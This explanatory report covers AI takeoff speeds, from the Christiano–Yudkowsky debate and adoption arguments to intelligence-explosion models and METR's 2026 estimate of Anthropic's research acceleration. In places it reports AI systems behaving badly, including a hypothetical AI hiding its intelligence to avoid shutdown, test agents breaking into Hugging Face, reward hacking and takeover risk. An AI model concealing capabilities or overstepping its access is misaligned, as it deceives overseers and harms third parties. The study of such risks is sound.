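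Yudkowsky also doubted that the economy would give the warning Christiano expected. Governments could hold up useful products for years, so he thought AI might destroy the world before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. Driverless taxis now operate in several cities, which dates the example, but the point about delay still holds. A capable AI might also hide what it could do. Alexander imagines a system that doubles in intelligence every six months and is two doublings short of being able to build a decisive weapon. It would need to pretend to be less intelligent for only a year to avoid being switched off.

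More fundamentally, Yudkowsky doubts that progress is smooth even when the right quantity is graphed. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to science and cities. Christiano answered that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. AI companies, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and would already have made any easy improvement. Yudkowsky granted that this difference should change the curve somewhat, but he saw no reason to be confident that a nearly human system would come well before a human-level one.

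Christiano seems to have been right in that exchange. As his argument implies, chatbots and coding assistants came into wide use before any decisive system existed. But Yudkowsky's reply about how long the intermediate stages would last is harder to dismiss. Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself must come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that "before" could mean five days as easily as five years. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies away, and if each produces 1.001, it keeps growing. A small, smooth change in the input can therefore make an enormous difference to the outcome.

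On the question of graphs, Christiano offered predictions about things people care about, such as the jobs AI does or the money customers pay for it. He argued that if Yudkowsky thought none of these captured the danger, Yudkowsky should name something that did. That is a fair demand in a debate between forecasters, but it does little to help governments, which need a measure of danger whether or not Yudkowsky can supply one.

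The two men struggled to find a test because both expected steady growth until the point where Yudkowsky expected everyone to die. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The result is some evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of AI progress, but little evidence about whether progress comes in jumps.

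### Adoption as the speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect slow change for a different reason. They distinguish progress in AI methods, which produces new capabilities, from building useful applications and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory may release a much better model every few months, but a company needs longer to turn it into a reliable product, and a hospital needs longer still to rewrite its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They therefore expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

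The main precedent for continuous-takeoff views is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took about 40 years. Hospitals have reasons to be at least as cautious with AI. When outside researchers tested a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it missed two thirds of the cases.

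Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people make limited use even of chatbots, which anyone with a phone can try. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of working-age American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Both figures are two years old, and use has grown since.

On this view, the speed of adoption also determines how quickly harm occurs and how quickly institutions learn from it. A flawed medical AI system cannot injure patients at a hospital that has not bought it. The first accidents happen at the first hospitals to use it, and regulators can study them while most other hospitals are still deciding whether to buy it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it. Institutions have many chances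 to intervene between development and deployment.

This argument is convincing for medicine, and probably for banking and the courts, but much less so for users who need nobody's permission, such as criminals and AI developers. Developers can use a new system on the day they finish training it, and they are the users who matter most if AI speeds up AI research. Harm can also come before deployment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slow adoption gave Hugging Face no protection, because no customer had adopted the agents.

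Narayanan and Kapoor have since accepted part of this criticism. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with several people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether AI that capable is near, which evidence about hospitals and factories cannot settle.

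Narayanan and Kapoor's case for more time is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's. His argument depends on weaker systems spreading quickly, because their economic effects would alarm governments, while theirs depends on AI spreading slowly. If adoption falls far behind capability, the economy could look ordinary while a few companies hold systems that are nearly decisive, which was Yudkowsky's point about self-driving cars. Slow adoption could therefore protect the public from bad products but also deprive it of a warning.

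### Experiments and supply chains

Even a far more intelligent researcher has to wait for some things. Cells take time to divide, and a trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. A new chip factory takes several years to build and depends on machines that only a few suppliers can make. If AI needs such things to become decisive, institutions would have at least as long as those things take, and they could see the factories being built.

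People who expect rapid AI progress accept much of this. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that human rules, a shortage of data and the speed of the outside world would all limit what extra intelligence could achieve. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Even that tenfold acceleration would leave regulators several years to act.

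How long physical limits would delay AI systems depends on which capability is decisive. In his lectures, Christiano lists hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons as advantages AI systems might have over humanity. Building many robots takes factories and metal, and a new weapon may need testing, but hacking and persuasion can use the computers and telephones that people already have. Research on AI software also needs far less from the physical world than biology does, apart from the chips it runs on. In his interview with Patel, Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left humans with little chance of controlling it.

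Some people who take AI progress seriously still expect a slower takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil debates Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. They agree that the difference is not huge and that society needs a workable plan either way. If Erdil is right, institutions will probably have years to learn, with about a one-in-five chance that they will not.

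### Where the years come from

A continuous takeoff can still be over in months, so the years in Christiano's test depend on a separate claim about how fast an economy can absorb new technology. A person could accept the argument about slightly worse versions and still reject that claim.

If the world passes the test, some breathing space is guaranteed, because the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling begins. To estimate roughly how much, suppose the first dangerous capability appears at the start of the four-year doubling and a decisive one at the end of the one-year doubling. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, they take four, two and one years, which leaves seven years to learn. If each takes a quarter as long, there are five years.

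Five to seven years would be enough to pass a law and perhaps revise it once, or to conclude one typical treaty. So even if Christiano's 2018 forecast had been exactly right, institutions would have had far less time than they had with nuclear weapons. The window could also be shorter or longer than calculated, because economic output is a poor measure of danger. It could open earlier if AI helped someone make a biological weapon before visibly affecting growth, and it could close earlier if a company built a decisive system before selling it to anyone.

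Some later writers also expected continuous progress, but over a shorter time. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman systems less than a year later. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

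The term "slow takeoff" probably made the hopeful conclusion seem better supported than it was. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complains that the term makes it easy to add other assumptions without stating them, for instance that people will have recognized the danger. He would rather forecast the time between particular milestones, such as the automation of coding and the automation of all AI research. Such forecasts would help governments more, since they could compare that time with how long they need to pass a law.

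### What Christiano thinks now

Christiano returned to the subject in three Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, and in the interview with Patel published on 16 November. He is now executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on making AI do what people intend, and he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He gave the lectures and the interview in a personal capacity.

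He told his audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover was high over the next three years and already meaningful over the next six to 12 months. In the interview, he said the risk over one year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers skipped precautions that would slow them down. If they built AI by the fastest and easiest route, he thought a takeover would be something like a coin flip. He stressed that these numbers were his own opinion and did not come from a quantitative model.

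His estimates appear to have risen quickly. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. Over the same two months, his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration in AI progress rose from about half to about two thirds, though he said the data were weak. Three years earlier, he had told Patel there was a 15 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030.

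| When | What Christiano was estimating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | The gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI | Years, rather than months or decades |
| 2023 | The arrival of extremely powerful AI | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| September 2026 | A catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November 2026 | An AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
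| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year if development does not slow | About 1 in 3 |

The rows answer different questions, so they are not a single series, but they all point towards less time. One reason was AI's progress in mathematics. Christiano argued that AI had brought more progress in the subject during October than in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also attracts much more investment. Another reason was evidence from Anthropic and the research group METR that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed.

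Christiano still holds that weaker versions come first. In *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 announcement that he was again taking charge of the centre, he writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to change between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face for a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. The second would behave similarly but be much smarter. In October, he told BetaKit in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had caused "very small-scale harms", but that similar behaviour in very powerful systems could do irreversible damage. This applies his 2018 argument to accidents rather than products, and implies that institutions should get warning shots before a takeover.

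Christiano has changed his mind about the timing. In an excerpt from the interview that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he says he is happy with many of his old predictions, but that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". In 2018 he thought policymakers would have time to understand and respond to AI, though he was already warning them to prepare. He now says risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice when things start going wrong and respond properly.

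His one-in-three scenario is also hard to reconcile with his old test. World output was still growing at roughly its usual rate in 2026. If superintelligence arrived within a year and soon transformed the economy, output would not have time to double over four years first, so the takeoff would be fast by his own definition. The scenario could still pass the test if the economy took many years to respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a normal technology, but the boom would then come too late to serve as a warning.

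Because he expects so little time, Christiano wants the leading AI companies to pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system partway through an intelligence explosion, and the American companies would feel unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

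In *Returning to ARC* he estimates that even a good effort to buy time would probably gain months or years, not the decades that governments had with nuclear weapons. He thinks an attempt to delay uncontrollable AI by four years, which is less than a typical treaty takes, would more likely fail than succeed, even after dramatic evidence of severe risk.

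## How could AI software research alone compress years of progress into months?

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year would be hard to believe if people had to do all the research. The usual explanation is that AI systems take over improving AI software, and each improvement helps them make the next. Economic models of this process suggest that full automation could fit several years of progress into one without any new chips. But the models depend on quantities that nobody has measured well, and two reasonable readings of the same data on computing power lead to opposite conclusions.

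### How better software becomes more researchers

Companies improve AI by using more computing power (compute) and by developing better software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count nearly everything except the chips as software, including the structure of a model, the way a company trains it, the training data and the extra programs that let it use tools. A software-only intelligence explosion would run through a loop:

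1. AI systems do research on AI software.
2. They find improvements that get more out of the same chips.
3. The company uses those chips to run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.
4. The stronger workforce finds the next improvement sooner.

Once AI can do the work of an expert, compute limits how many AI researchers a company can run, and companies already have a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one working day, so OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computation than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that the first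 expert-level systems may need far more. If a system needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until better software reduced the computation needed.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people did most of the work, and the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. According to Chan and colleagues, a fully automated workforce could grow by the same factor in months or years, even if software efficiency improved no faster than it does now.

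A company can also put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design, make and install. A government watching for new chip factories would see nothing unusual, and Eth and Davidson point out that rules based on how much compute a company uses would quickly become outdated.

### When the loop fizzles out

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers the next doubling requires.

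| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if the number triples each time | Time | Papers needed, if it grows by half each time | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

Research gets harder each time the workforce doubles. If the difficulty less than doubles, progress accelerates, and if it more than doubles, progress slows down. If it exactly doubles, the workforce keeps doubling every two months.

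Chan and colleagues put the same contest into an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when labour is added, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that under full automation with a fixed number of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good supports twice as much research labour. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β.

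The ratio λ/β, or r, measures the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of quality, and about 1.7 if it grows by half.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. This makes r about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.39, an increase of about 31 per cent, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is about how long software improvements have recently taken to double the efficiency of AI training.

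| Doublings completed | Software quality | Months elapsed | Length of the latest doubling | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 10.5 | 2.6 months | 2 times |
| 6 | 64 | 15.1 | 1.1 months | 5 times |
| 9 | 512 | 17.2 | 15 days | 11 times |

At the pace in the last row, what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

If the doublings continued this way, infinitely many of them would fit into less than 19 months. Chan and colleagues take such results as a sign that the model breaks down in the limit, since researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips have a maximum speed. They add that economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year, but growth in an explosion would be many times faster. The early rows of the table are therefore more believable than the last one.

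### How well does anyone know r?

The case for acceleration looks weaker once the uncertainty is included. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but their 90 per cent ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, the threshold for acceleration. Eth and Davidson rely on earlier estimates by the research group Epoch AI. They consider the estimate for image recognition the most relevant, and it has a central value of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

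Even these ranges may be too narrow, because researchers cannot observe r directly. They estimate it by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew, and they often measure effort by counting researchers or paper authors. Companies were also adding chips rapidly during the same years. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help mainly on large systems. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might find fewer such improvements, and r would be lower than estimates based on past data.

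Accounting for other omissions would raise the estimate. Most studies leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. The equation also treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues suspect that this undervalues capability, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

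Progress could still be fast with r below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software doubles in the first month after full automation and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this is roughly how fast the best AI systems improve today with the help of new chips, and it would happen when AI was already as good as human experts. If r were 3 instead, the second doubling would take 19 days and the fifth less than five days.

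### How many years of progress in one year?

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, gives a better-known estimate. They start from the moment when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Full automation would cause a large, sudden increase in research labour. Davidson and Houlden model this jump as an initial speed-up, while Chan and colleagues leave it out by starting at today's pace. Davidson and Houlden also assume that there is a limit to how much software can improve.

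| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges, holding the amount of compute constant. The results, which they ask readers to treat as very rough, were:

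| Progress at recent rates | Chance of fitting it into one year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

It took three years to get from GPT-2, whose output was mostly incoherent, to the first ChatGPT. A similar amount of progress in one year, starting from AI that matched top human researchers, would probably produce systems well beyond human experts in many fields. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has accounted for half of past AI progress, so six years' worth of software improvement in the simulations counts as three years of overall progress.

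The 60 per cent applies only if AI can already do all the research and nobody pauses to check safety or understand what the systems are doing. The overall chance of such an explosion also depends on whether, and when, companies will reach full automation, which has to be estimated separately.

The inputs involve a lot of guesswork. The evidence for the initial speed-up includes a survey of five AI researchers. Their answers implied that software progress would be 10 times as fast when they estimated the total, and 28 times as fast when they estimated each source of speed separately. For r, Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because better training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to about 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then cut it to 3 because experiments would no longer get more compute each year,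 to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that come with larger systems, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. The result is close to the starting figure only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel.

The ceiling is even harder to estimate. They guess that training the first AI able to automate all AI research might take 10^28 calculations, while a human brain does perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. That suggests room for a ten-thousandfold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people, and they expect further large gains from better data and learning methods. To get ten years of progress in one, the ceiling has to be far away and r has to stay high until software gets close to it.

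Weaker AI systems might also use up the easiest improvements before automation is complete, leaving fewer for the explosion. To check this, Davidson and Houlden ran a version of the model with a gradual run-up to full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from below 20 per cent to above 30 per cent, but they presume this is because they also gave that version a higher r and a more distant ceiling. The check therefore does not really answer the objection.

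### Limits to parallel work

Twenty million researchers would duplicate each other's experiments and wait for each other's results, so they would work less than 20 million times as fast as one. Models of innovation usually account for this by capping λ at 1, so that doubling the number of researchers at most doubles the pace. Chan and colleagues' value of 1.40 is above that cap and implies that researchers become more productive as their numbers grow.

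The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but for a given r, a lower λ makes the acceleration more gradual. If r stays at 1.4 and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast when λ is 1. When λ is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, it takes about three years, which would give institutions about a year longer to respond.

In reply, Davidson and Houlden distinguish between having more researchers and having faster ones. In their median case, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast, because a single faster worker doesn't duplicate anyone's efforts. Together, these changes make progress 15 times as fast with 900 times as much thinking. Limits to parallel work would therefore waste most of the extra labour but still leave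 a large acceleration.

### Each trip round the loop takes time

A company has to develop one AI system before that system can help develop the next, but the standard models treat improvement as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time. He argues that true runaway growth, in which a model predicts infinite capability by a certain date, is harder to reach than the standard equations suggest.

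If every trip takes at least a week, AI can complete at most 52 in a year. Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, however large, so capability is still finite at the end of the year. Runaway growth needs infinitely many trips, which must shorten quickly enough to fit into a limited time. If the first trip took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if the trips took a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so there would be no runaway even though the trips shrink towards zero.

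Ord thinks companies are very unlikely to cut the time between AI generations to near zero. An AI system might take seconds to rewrite the program that manages its own work, but better methods for the main training run take months to develop. The quickest improvements leave the underlying model unchanged, so he expects them to run out early. He thinks progress is more likely to accelerate while AI replaces human researchers, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once AI does all the research, and eventually level off.

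This is only modestly reassuring, because growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord notes that even a simple tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. If the time between generations stops falling while research keeps accelerating, each new system must also be a larger advance on the last. Ord warns that society could then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

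Ord's argument strengthens a familiar objection, that training a leading model can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the last four of the nine doublings together take little more than three months, about as long as one such run, so they could not each depend on a model trained from scratch.

Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could reduce delays from training by continuing to improve the same model after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the run. Davidson and Houlden tested the second approach in a variant of their model, where the length of training has to halve each time the pace of progress doubles. In their rough median case for an explosion, software has to double five times before the pace doubles, and shortening the training requires a sixth doubling. This changed their main results by no more than two percentage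 points.

But that variant assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts. A tenfold increase in pace would require a three-month run to shrink to about nine days. Software hundreds of times more efficient could make this possible if the company used some of the gain to shorten runs rather than to increase capability. Training time therefore seems a better reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios than to doubt that three years of progress could happen in one.

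### Do experiments need ever more compute?

Researchers test new ideas by running experiments on chips. With a fixed number of chips, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for a turn. They could compensate by choosing experiments more carefully, running smaller ones and wasting fewer on bugs. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, a company can keep speeding up research by adding researchers alone, but if it is below 1, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort however many researchers there are.

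In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, compute and staff can easily replace each other, with an estimated elasticity of 2.58.

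But the leading models also grew enormously in those years, so experiments near their size became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

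The data are too poor to settle which reading is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every year, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The true ratio is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used only a tenth of its R&D compute in 2024, with experiments using the rest. A constant error in the ratio would not change the estimated elasticity, but a ratio that rose or fell over the decade could.

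Extrapolating from small experiments to large models, a common answer to this problem, would be enough only if AI researchers kept getting better at it as models grew. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales and that further work might improve the technique. But a fixed ability to extrapolate gives only a one-off gain. For example, if an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training the leading models in the same proportion.

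Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at 1, midway between the optimistic and pessimistic cases. They also cite interviews with AI researchers who thought a tenfold cut in their compute would slow their progress by only 40 per cent. This suggests compute matters less than the pessimistic case implies, although the researchers were guessing about conditions they had not worked under. If the elasticity is near zero, the 60 per cent estimate is far too high.

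Even then, AI progress would not stop, because the supply of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year. But progress would depend on how fast companies could build data centres and fill them with chips, which takes longer than rewriting software and is much easier for outsiders to see.

### If AI can do only part of the research

Most of these calculations begin when AI can do all of AI research, but some tasks may take a long time to automate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. Eth and Davidson reply that human researchers would concentrate on the tasks that AI could not do. That would help, but those tasks would still limit how fast research could go.

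AI could remove this limit by taking over the remaining tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement. More efficient AI provides more research labour per chip, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another, so running more copies of the same AI would not be enough to keep progress accelerating. Chan and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the problem. But that work goes beyond software alone, and they know of no data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

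Partial automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt", an acceleration that later stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Some improvements also soon reach a limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, as with making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

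The same unevenness could affect what AI learns to do outside the laboratory. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can make up for the shortage by generating their own attempts and checking which ones work, but in biology, checking may require a slow, expensive experiment. Cunningham and colleagues model a possible result, in which AI research speeds up but the wider economy does not.

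The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because the feedback loop can weaken at any step, even when no people are involved. They multiply three quantities: how much better algorithms get with more research, how much more capable better algorithms make AI, and how much research a more capable AI adds. If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or chips, and this could happen before automation is complete. By their rough calculation, the product was still below 1 in 2026 but was rising.

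## What do the measurements of 2026 show about acceleration?

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast as before, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR thinks this was mainly because Anthropic's researchers were using AI. This is some of the best evidence so far that AI is already speeding up its own development. But Anthropic withheld most of the underlying evidence from the public, and an index of released models from all companies has risen more steadily. A doubled pace could also level off instead of leading to an intelligence explosion.

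### The companies' own figures

Earlier evidence came mostly from the AI companies, and much of it was about code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. Anthropic also tested how much each new model could speed up training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. All these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

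Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the code figure is still informative. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. If AI writes longer code than people do for the same job, the true gain would be smaller.

Anthropic reported in September that its AI system Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and engineering in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the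 first quarter. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a target rather than a measurement.

Surveys are even harder to interpret. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI tools had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. The speed estimate probably overstates the gain in value, since people may spend the time they save on less important tasks. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even the lower figures. The same month, in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

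A claim that AI makes staff four times as productive can also mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict test, which is whether Anthropic would be just as well off without AI assistance if its technical employees did everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast. According to the post, it is very unlikely that the company's AI was that useful.

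By August, Anthropic's public position was that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests. METR later read the private version of the risk report that stated this position. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold acceleration, and that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but "roughly twice" would have given readers a better idea of what the company knew.

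### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to test the unreleased models, so their results depend on scores that Anthropic supplied.

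The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on this index before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
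| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The main estimate means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two years at its old pace. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, and 2.9 would mean nearly three years of progress at the old pace in one year.

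The estimate also depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 times in its technical document for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The unreleased models' scores make it less likely that Anthropic had simply made one unusually large advance in the spring.

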